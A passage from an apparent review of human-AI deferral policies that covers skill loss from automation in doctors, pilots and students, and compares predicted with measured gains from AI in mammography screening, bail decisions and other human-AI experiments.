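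But a Japanese study with a similar arrangement, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in doctors' unaided detection rate over time in 4,712 matched examinations. The hospital had installed AI in half of its endoscopy units, so doctors worked both with and without it from 2021 to 2023. Doctors who had started with a rate of at least 25% continued to improve, even without the AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the same group suggests that these doctors may have learned from the AI, but acknowledges that the study cannot easily separate such learning from other effects. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons.

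### Pilots' manual and mental skills

Some skills seem to fade much faster than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

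Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in 16 airline pilots who flew regularly but left much of the work to automation. The pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

The 16 pilots' scanning and control skills were mostly intact, even though only two said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer.

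Navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally manages the route, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after aborting the landing. Nearly all could operate the older radio equipment. Their mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

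Casner and colleagues also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings and made instruments fail. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but often did not work out what it was in time. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 let the plane slow until the stall warning sounded.

The study had no comparison group and no earlier test of the same pilots, so its results can't show how much skill they had lost. The pilots whose thoughts wandered most during the session made more navigation errors, which could mean that years of inattention had weakened their skills or only that they were inattentive that day. Still, diagnosing a problem and choosing the next step are typical of the tasks a machine leaves to a person, and the 1971 study suggests that these abilities need the most practice.

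### Skills that people never acquire

Experienced workers lose skills, and new workers may never acquire them if a machine does the work that earlier workers learned from. The evidence for the second problem is stronger because it includes a large randomised trial.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The trial covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students had either GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, a tutoring version with safeguards for learning, or no AI. The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that access to the chat version improved performance by 48% and the tutor by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students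 who had used the chat version did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm.

The students were learning new material, so the 17% measures skill they failed to acquire. The trial was also short, and it tested help with every problem rather than deferral of a few. But it shows that people can do much better with a machine while learning less, so good results during assisted training don't guarantee unaided ability later.

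Staff turnover could slowly lower a deferral system's accuracy. Suppose a team is right on 80% of deferred cases. Each year a tenth of its members leave, and their replacements reach only 70% because the machine now handles the easier cases on which people used to learn. The team's average then falls by about one point a year, even if the members who stay lose no skill. A study that followed the same people from year to year would not detect this decline.

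The error reverses if the records come from a team that already works with heavy automation. If a new policy sends the team more cases, its members may relearn old skills or acquire new ones, and the old records would understate their later accuracy.

### How today's division of labour affects later ability

Heydari's paper, from September 2026, calls its approach adaptive complementarity. It is a framework for choosing how people and AI work together that takes account of how each choice changes their later abilities. The arrangement at time t, written I_t, includes who does which task and who sees the AI's advice. The state X_t includes the skills and habits that earlier arrangements have produced. The next state depends on both, along with chance events ε:

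X_{t+1} = F(X_t, I_t, ε_{t+1})

A manager can change the arrangement overnight, but giving a task back to someone does not immediately restore the skill to do it. A new arrangement is therefore better than the existing one only if

Δ + γL > κ

where Δ is the immediate difference in performance, L is the difference in the value of the future that each choice leads to, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to the future, and κ is the cost of switching. An offline evaluation estimates only Δ.

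Heydari describes two ways that delegation can lead to more delegation. In the first, people who delegate more get less practice and become less able, which makes further delegation more attractive. A developer who updated a deferral policy every year could cause this without noticing, because each update would give the machine more of the cases that people needed for practice. In the second, called effort crowd-out, people check less but stay just as able. Better incentives could solve the second problem, but the first may require retraining. To tell them apart, Heydari suggests testing people under standard conditions that give them good reason to try hard.

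The choice of comparison can also hide a decline. In one of Heydari's examples, accuracy with AI falls from 90% to 85% while unaided human accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The AI's apparent benefit to the person grows from 10 points to 15, although the results are worse. If the AI alone is right 75% of the time, the complementarity gain stays at 10 points, because the AI replaces the person as the better of the two. Deferral value is less misleading here because it falls when the person gets worse.

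A general skills test could also miss a loss of skill. Heydari constructs two histories that both leave a person with 68% unaided accuracy but with different abilities on the cases the AI gets wrong, and the best way to divide the work differs between them. The framework shows what to measure, but its examples and simulation do not estimate how fast real skills decline.

### A projection for the running example

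In the running example, the policy defers 200 of 1,000 cases. The person's logged accuracy on them is 80% and the machine's is 60%, so the predicted gain is 4 points. If the person's accuracy changes by 2 points a year, the gain changes by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points a year.

| Years after launch | Gain if accuracy falls | Gain if accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
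| 5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

If the decline continued at the same rate, the gain would reach zero after ten years, and the average gain over that decade would be 2 points, half of what the developer predicted. The decline may be less steady. If the person's accuracy fell ten points in the first year and none afterwards, the gain would drop to 2 points by the end of that year.

A three-month trial would have almost no chance of detecting the steady decline, because the person's accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point in that time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two periods, the developer would need about 100,000 deferred cases in each. A two-point difference would require about 6,300 in each.

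Regular practice could be worthwhile even if it made the system slightly less accurate at first. The machine is right 97.5% of the time on the 800 routine cases, and the person 95%. If the policy also gave the person 50 of these cases, the system would make about 1.25 fewer correct decisions per 1,000, lowering its accuracy by about 0.1 points. If the practice stopped the decline completely, it would prevent a loss of 0.4 points by the end of the first year and 2 points by the end of the fifth. The organisation could avoid the initial loss by using the machine's answers as the final decisions on the practice cases, and the person could then use those answers as feedback.

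### Whether feedback and practice preserve skill

There is some evidence that training with a machine can improve people's unaided work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies by each of six newly trained doctors. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer on each inspection, although many of those times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think the AI's frequent alerts taught the trainees to look more carefully.

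The study was retrospective, and the precision of its comparison depends more on the number of doctors than on the 6,000 patients. If detection rates vary between doctors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between the average rates of two groups of three doctors has a standard error of about 4 points. A gap of 5 points could easily be due to which doctors happened to be in each group.

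The students in Turkey are a less encouraging example. Those with the tutor did far better while they had it, but afterwards its main benefit was that it avoided the harm the chat version caused. Deferral may also teach less than either of these tools, because the AI in the colonoscopy studies marked growths as the doctor looked, while a machine that defers a case may give no information about it.

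There is also little evidence that regular practice without AI preserves skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, but they cite no test of whether this helps. Unaided detection fell at the Polish clinics even though they already had days without AI, but it did not fall among the Japanese doctors, who also alternated between working with and without AI.

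The seven pilots who at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, but with 16 pilots, the study could also have missed a real benefit. Eleven of the pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, so they practised moving the controls while the flight director still calculated which way to steer. A radiologist who reads a few routine scans each week might similarly stay good at recognising normal tissue but get worse at the difficult scans that the software defers.

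## Predicted gains from deferral compared with gains measured in use

The most direct test of an offline estimate is to put the same policy into use and compare the result with the prediction, but researchers have hardly ever done this. Breast screening comes closest, because hospitals and companies simulated many ways of using AI on old mammograms before screening programmes tried similar ones. Even there, the policy in use usually differs from the simulated one, or the two studies measure different outcomes.

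Some researchers suspect that gains found offline tend to disappear in practice. This happened in breast screening with an older generation of software. Recent AI systems have a better record, and some programmes that adopted them found more cancers than the simulations could have predicted.

### Computer-aided detection

Around 2000, American clinics began using computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The radiologist still decides every case, so CAD is not a deferral system.

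Early studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography were promising. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, ran CAD on earlier scans of women later found to have cancer. Reviewers judged that 115 of those scans had shown enough to justify a recall, and CAD marked the cancer on 77% of them. Freer and Ulissey (2001), in *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection*, tested CAD on 12,860 new mammograms. Radiologists read each mammogram unaided and could revise their decision after seeing CAD's marks. With CAD, they found 19.5% more cancers than they had unaided, and the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

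In that design, the second look can only add to the cancers found in the first, so the gain would look too large if radiologists searched less carefully the first time.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that could have been chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed.

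*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered more than 600,000 digital mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 scans both with computer-aided detection (CAD) and without it. Among the 107 radiologists who read scans both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it.

Human behaviour probably explains much of this gap. In the early tests, the software marked many missed cancers, but it also marked a lot of normal tissue, and the benefit depended on radiologists telling the two apart. But neither large study was randomised, so differences between facilities, patients and equipment may also have contributed.

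### What simulations assume about the reader

Simulating deferral requires an assumption about what the radiologist will do with the scans that the software passes on. In some simulations, most of the predicted gain comes from that assumption.

In *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024) used records from a Turkish screening programme with 105 cancers, 68 of which two radiologists had found at screening. They simulated a policy in which the AI clears the lowest-scoring scans and one radiologist reads the rest. They report that this would cut the number of readings by 69.5% and find 100 cancers.

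The AI would have cleared five of the 105 scans with cancer, leaving 100 for the radiologist. The prediction therefore assumes that one radiologist would find every cancer in her queue. In practice, two radiologists had found only 67 of those 100. If the single radiologist did as well as they had, the policy would find 67 cancers, one fewer than the existing programme, so all of the predicted gain comes from an unstated improvement in human accuracy.

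Some improvement is plausible, because 19 of the 33 cancers in the queue that the radiologists had missed scored above the AI's threshold for a positive result. A radiologist who saw the scores might well catch some of them. But others may have been invisible at the time, since many of the missed cancers were only found between screening rounds.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) state the same assumption explicitly and vary it in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They applied an AI risk score to 114,229 American mammograms, of which 864 showed cancer. At a cautious threshold, the AI clears 36% of the scans without a radiologist reading them, including 30 with cancers that radiologists had caught. The remaining scans include 129 with cancers that radiologists had missed.

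If radiologists found 10% of those 129 under the new policy, the programme would miss about 17 more cancers than before. At 30%, it would miss about nine fewer. The break-even point is 30/129, or 23%. Bernstein and colleagues call these rates hypothetical and say the true rate is unknown. They expect radiologists to find more cancers in a smaller queue where cancer is more common, but also to recall more healthy women.

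Under some policies, better reading by radiologists can't make up for the cancers the AI misses. At a threshold where the AI clears 75% of scans, the cleared scans include 141 cancers that radiologists had caught. Radiologists had missed only 66 of the cancers in the remaining scans, so even if they now caught every one, 75 more cancers would be missed than before.

### Decision referral in German screening

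The closest pairing of a simulation with a large study of actual use comes from Germany, where the company Vara developed both the software and the approach, called decision referral. The software classifies the cases on which it is most confident and refers the rest to a radiologist.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated deferral on old mammograms. The software has two thresholds. It classifies exams that score below the lower threshold as normal. If an exam scores above the upper threshold and a radiologist is about to call it normal, a "safety net" warns the radiologist. To avoid guessing how radiologists would respond, Leibig and colleagues assumed that they would accept every confident classification, right or wrong.

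On exams from two sites that had supplied no training data, the software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. Decision referral still raised the radiologist's sensitivity from 87.2% to 89.8% and specificity from 93.4% to 94.3%, while the software correctly classified 63% of exams as normal. The rise in specificity means about one-seventh fewer false alarms.

PRAIM, the study of the system in use, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each exam, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus meeting decided whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared women for whom at least one radiologist had used the AI viewer to women for whom neither had.

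The AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women and the other group had 5.7, so the detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted these figures for the AI's classification of each exam and for which radiologists had read it. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer, and some of them read the exams tagged "normal" in it, then switched to their older software for the rest. The older software had features that helped with suspicious cases, and consensus meetings were easier when all the readers had used the same viewer. As a result, the group without AI contained more of the difficult exams. Before adjustment, the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The simulation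 applied the software to every exam, so it did not include this behaviour.

The measured gain in detection was larger than the simulation could have shown for the screening programme as a whole. Leibig and colleagues used only cancers that screening had found, so by definition the two radiologists together had found all of them. In the simulation, the AI could get credit for a cancer that one radiologist had missed, but not for one that both had missed. This limit in the data explains part of the gap between the simulated and measured gains, and that part is not evidence that radiologists changed their behaviour.

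The predicted fall in false alarms did not appear. Radiologists sent 112.7 exams per 1,000 to a consensus meeting with AI and 111.1 without it, and this time their behaviour explains most of the gap between prediction and result. The simulation assumed that nobody would question an exam the software classified as normal, but radiologists sent 8,032 of those exams to a consensus meeting, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read the exams tagged normal, the consensus meeting rate was 19% lower and the recall rate 15% lower than in the group without AI. The gain in detection fell only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

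For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so some of those 8,032 referrals came from radiologists who had not seen the tag. The result might have been closer to the prediction if both radiologists had used the viewer.

Radiologists also rejected many of the safety net's warnings. They saw 2,233, accepted 1,077 (48%) and found 204 cancers as a result, or 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second reader might have caught some. Only later follow-up will show how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings pointed to a real cancer.

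### Exams marked as normal

A "normal" tag could make radiologists careless. PRAIM allows an unusual check of this because the software classified every exam but showed its classification only in the AI viewer. The table compares exams the software classified as normal in the groups read with and without that viewer, using rates calculated from the published counts.

| Exams classified as normal by the AI | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
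|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

At the rate in the right-hand column, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the left-hand group instead of 20. The difference is barely larger than chance would readily produce. It is consistent with the earlier evidence of automation bias among mammogram readers, but it may have a simpler explanation. Radiologists chose which viewer to use, and someone who noticed something odd on an exam tagged normal may have opened it in the older software, which would move cancers from the left-hand column to the right.

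Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce needless recalls by making radiologists less likely to doubt a normal exam. The raw counts don't support this, since the recall rate was slightly higher where radiologists used the AI viewer. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged exams, compared with 30 seconds on exams with neither a tag nor a warning. But normal exams are quicker to read anyway, and the study could not measure reading times without AI.

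If the tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, that is far fewer than the 204 found through the safety net. Radiologists were also still learning to use the system during the study, and Eisemann and colleagues note that radiologists' behaviour might change as they get used to it.

### Leaving low-risk exams unread

The recalculation in which nobody reads the normal exams is an offline estimate, because it keeps the radiologists' recorded decisions on all the others. Cancer would be about 2.4 times as common in the smaller queue as in the full one, and people tend to call more cases positive when positives are more common. The predicted 15% fall in recalls might therefore shrink or disappear.

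Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, simulated a policy in which AI clears low-risk exams without a reader. The simulation covered nearly 16,000 exams and suggested that radiologists could skip over 70% of them with no loss of sensitivity, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists*. The researchers' hospital later helped test a similar policy in a trial of 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. According to a summary from the Institut national du cancer, the trial applied two strategies in parallel to the same women: standard double reading, and a partly autonomous strategy in which exams the AI rated low-risk counted as normal.

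Radiologists read about a third of the exams under the new strategy. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that they found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. As predicted, the policy was safe, and detection was better than the simulation had suggested. However, the German recalculation predicts that a similar policy would reduce recalls.

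Radiologists would be expected to find more cancers and recall more women if their threshold fell in a queue with more cancer in it. But the AI also assisted them with the exams they read, and its marks could have had the same effect. Both strategies covered the same women, so differences between patients can't explain the result.

Denmark has a similar pair of results, one simulated and one measured. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation in which AI cleared normal exams, recalled women with suspicious ones and left the rest to radiologists. It predicted 62.6% less reading and 25.1% fewer false positives, with no meaningful loss of sensitivity. These figures match a 2022 Danish study. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when Danish screening later adopted AI, reading fell by 33.5%, the false-positive rate fell from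 2.39% to 1.63% (about 32%), and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000.

The Danish programme saved about half as much reading as the simulation predicted but did better than predicted on false positives. The saving was smaller because the programme used AI to assist radiologists instead of letting it decide exams alone. The improvements in accuracy are harder to interpret because they come from comparing periods before and after AI was introduced.

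British researchers reported both live and simulated results from one programme in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. In live use, AI served as an extra reader, which found more cancers and raised the measured recall rate by 11.3%. The study also simulated two ways of using AI to reduce reading, which would have lowered recalls by 5.8% and 12.2%. These reductions are predictions that assume radiologists would read as they did before.

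### Flags that radiologists can overrule

When AI replaces one of two readers, it flags some women whom no radiologist found suspicious. In the old records, these women were never discussed at a consensus meeting or recalled, so the person running the simulation has to assume a decision for them.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD had radiologists review these cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and that any exam above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. As mentioned earlier, radiologists in this trial recalled far fewer of the women flagged only by AI than of those flagged only by one radiologist.

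That difference shows how inaccurate a simulation could be. For every 1,000 women flagged only by AI, the meetings recalled 46. A simulation that treated the AI's flags like a radiologist's would predict 142 recalls, and one that acted on every flag would predict 1,000. It is unclear whether the meetings were right to dismiss so many flags, because some of the other 954 women may have had cancers that the meetings missed.

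Pesapane, Nicosia and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* that one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. Eisemann and colleagues add that the recall rate was 4% lower with AI. The gain in detection was small, but using one radiologist with AI would halve the number of readings.

Results for consensus meetings varied much more. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, lists how the number of meetings changes when AI replaces one reader. The number fell by 21% in ScreenTrustCAD. One retrospective study predicted a rise of 305% at one AI threshold and 113% at a stricter one, while another that matched the AI's threshold to human readers predicted almost no change. Much of the disagreement between predictions and results therefore comes from where the developer sets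 the threshold.

ScreenTrustCAD did not test how radiologists behave when they are the only human reader. Two radiologists and the AI read every exam, and the researchers worked out afterwards what each combination of readers would have found. If radiologists search harder when nobody else will check the scan, or rely more on the AI when it is the only other reader, then actually replacing one radiologist with the AI would give different results from these estimates.

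### Single reading in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial removed the second radiologist for most women in its AI group. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which the AI scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The random assignment makes the trial the strongest evidence about AI in screening.

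*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44.2% less reading. False positives did not rise significantly. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 under standard reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

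Finding more cancers is a benefit only if some of them would have done harm. Researchers therefore look at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. In several retrospective studies, researchers tried to predict how many of these AI could prevent. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran AI on the earlier screening exams of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers, while two radiologists judged whether the cancer had been visible. Eisemann and colleagues put the predicted share from such studies at 20% to 40%. In the Turkish records used by Seker and colleagues, the AI scored 15 of 29 interval cancers as positive.

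The trial found a smaller reduction than predicted. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a fall of 12%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, but the result is compatible with both no benefit and the lower half of the predicted range.

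Radiologists' decisions probably account for part of the shortfall. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7 of the software, the version used in MASAI, gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers in Norwegian data. But a top score prevents an interval cancer only if a radiologist recalls the woman. In MASAI, roughly one exam in ten went to double reading, while radiologists recalled only about 2.2% of women. Even if every woman they recalled had a top score, they must have cleared nearly four in five of the women with top scores. Most of those decisions were correct, since the great majority of these women had no cancer.

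MASAI also tested a different policy from the one used for the predictions. The retrospective studies assumed that AI would be added to the existing readers, whereas MASAI removed the second radiologist for about 90% of exams. Any cancers missed because there was no second radiologist lower the number detected in MASAI.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from extra cancers found at screening, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers might have appeared at a later screening round or might never have caused symptoms, and two years of follow-up can't show which. There is a similar question about PRAIM, where AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Of that increase, 0.6 per 1,000 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not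 spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so.

### Bail decisions

When police arrest someone in the United States, a judge decides whether the person waits for trial in jail or at home. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City cases to predict who would fail to appear in court if released. They calculated that following its ranking could reduce failures to appear, which they call "crime" in their main analysis, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

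Those figures are for an algorithm that makes the decisions itself. Courts that adopt risk scores normally give them to a judge, who can ignore them. In 2011, Kentucky made a risk score compulsory in these decisions and told judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless the judge gave a reason not to. Stevenson (2018) studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*.

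Judges changed the way they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. The changes then faded as judges went back to their old habits. Failures to appear and crimes by released defendants also increased a little. The New York simulation had suggested that jailing could be greatly reduced without such increases, but this did not happen.

Judges' behaviour clearly explains why releases rose so little, since following the law's default would have released far more people. It less certainly explains the whole gap between the two studies. Kentucky used a simple points-based score, and its law was meant to increase releases, not to improve the choice of whom to release. Releasing more people by almost any method would be expected to increase failures to appear. Judges may also have good reasons to overrule a score, such as a threat made in the courtroom, although the overall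 results in Kentucky show little sign of a benefit from doing so.

Because the change faded, an evaluation that stopped a few months after the law took effect would have overstated the law's lasting effect. An early evaluation of a mammography tool could instead understate the lasting effect if radiologists slowly learn to use the tool well.

### Combining human and machine judgements

Outside screening and the courts, most of the evidence comes from experiments that measure how well people and machines do together, with no prediction made beforehand. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 of them. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and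 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something.

This is strong evidence against assuming a complementarity gain. It is weaker evidence about deferral, because in most of these experiments the person saw the AI's output and made every decision.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether the success of an earlier fact-checking experiment would carry over to other tasks. They collected answers from over 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. Their system compared the people's confidence with the AI's and chose one answer for each question. It was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for the human raters' majority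 answer.

A gain of 0.4 percentage points on 952 test questions is about four more correct answers. The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect choice between them would have gained far more. The system couldn't find those questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Changes in human behaviour can't explain this shortfall, because the human answers had been recorded beforehand.

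Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase could have been due to chance. People mostly adopted correct suggestions and corrected few of the wrong ones.

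Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same two problems on a larger scale, with 3,957 items that included unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of items and the AI on 65.3%. Choosing perfectly between them on each item would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the more accurate source alone.

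With one form of AI assistance, raters' accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of all items on which raters could correct the AI therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%, and the highest accuracy that perfect deferral could reach fell from 78.0% to about 72.4%. A developer who estimated that maximum from unassisted answers and then gave raters the assistance would overestimate it by more than five points. Overall human accuracy changed by less than one point, so monitoring it would have done little to reveal the problem. The comparison was not randomised, and the assistant lacked the web search that the AI used on some datasets, which may have made its suggestions worse.

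A classroom experiment on stock ordering had a better result. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants decided how much of a product to order in each period of a simulated business. A language model that used a standard ordering formula scored 0.482 in normalised profit by itself. Participants who saw only the formula's recommendation scored 0.466. Those who saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning before deciding scored 0.534, about 11% more than the language model alone.

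The participants helped most where the model got the situation wrong, for instance when it did not detect that an order had been lost. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of individuals, depending on the product, did better with the model than they or the model would have done alone. The participants' degree of control seems to have mattered. When the model placed the orders and a person could only offer guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than the model's score without help.

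On the three classroom cases, an automated method scored 0.482 and the participants scored 0.534, about a tenth higher. The same kind of method scored 0.538 on the study's full benchmark of 1,320 cases. Comparing the participants' score with that benchmark figure would make it look as if people had added nothing, because the two scores come from different cases.

### Gaps that have other causes

Very few studies report both a prediction and a result for the same policy, and none described here keeps everything else the same. The German pair comes from one company and one national programme, but the simulation covers one reader and the study in use covers two. The Spanish pair shares a hospital, the Danish pair shares a country, and the two bail studies share neither a place nor an algorithm. A gap between a prediction and a result can't be attributed to human behaviour until these other differences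 are accounted for.

Software changes between simulation and clinical use, and sometimes during clinical use. Vara updated its AI models three times while PRAIM was running. In the Norwegian comparison of two versions of one product, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and the older one to 87.1%. That difference is larger than the gain in sensitivity Leibig and colleagues predicted from decision referral.

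The results also depend on which person the machine replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* reports a simulation using records in which the second reader was usually the more experienced one. Cancer detection fell when the AI took that reader's place, as the researchers had expected. A hospital that assigned its readers differently could get another result from the same software, even if every radiologist read as before.

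Averaging across trials doesn't remove these differences. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study and reports a 13% higher detection rate with AI, with a confidence interval from 17% lower to 55% higher. The review advises against using the figure because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

Predictions of saved time are also uncertain because reading scans is only part of radiologists' work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated that replacing one of two readers in Norway would save 3.3 working years annually, or 4.5% of all radiologists' work at the country's breast centres. Each recall takes about an hour, and on their assumptions the saving would disappear if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%. That rate depends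 partly on how readily radiologists call a scan suspicious, so this prediction also depends on their behaviour. The recall rate barely changed in PRAIM, fell by about a fifth in Denmark, and rose by nearly 15% in the Spanish trial. A rise of that size would take Norway's rate to about 3.7% and use up roughly a quarter of the time saved.

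## How to estimate deferral value when people respond to the policy

A developer who expects human accuracy to change can try to predict how people will respond to a new policy or measure their response in a trial. The most complete attempt at prediction is in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026). They measured people's accuracy at each level of machine confidence, used the results to predict how well five policies would perform, and then tested all five with new participants.

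### Human accuracy at each level of machine confidence

The task is to decide whether a statement is true or false. For each statement, the machine gives an assessment x, the probability that the statement is true. The assessments are calibrated, so 70% of the statements with an x of 0.7 are true. V(x) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. If people check less carefully when the machine is confident, V(x) is lower at those values, so the developer doesn't need a separate model of effort or bias.

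A developer can reuse V for another policy if human accuracy depends only on x and not on the policy behind x. For example, people who see "70%" must do equally well whether the machine assessed every such statement at 0.7, or assessed half of them at 0.5 and half at 0.9 and showed people only the average. The wording of the message must not matter either.

This assumption allows for people who weigh evidence badly or make less effort, as long as their behaviour depends only on x. It can fail if people and the machine use the same clues. Suppose a person always reaches the same assessment as the machine. If that assessment is 0.5 for every statement, the person can only guess. But if "50%" is an average of correct assessments of 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones, the person is always right.

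The best policy applies the standard deferral rule, with V(x) as the human accuracy. The machine alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so it should decide the case when this exceeds V(x) and defer when V(x) is higher. If the graph of V curves upward, people do at least as well with the exact x as with a vaguer signal, so the policy should show it to them. The accuracy of the best policy is then

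E[ max(V(x), x, 1 − x) ]

Under a policy that hides x, people know at most the share of true statements among those deferred. If that share is s, the accuracy is

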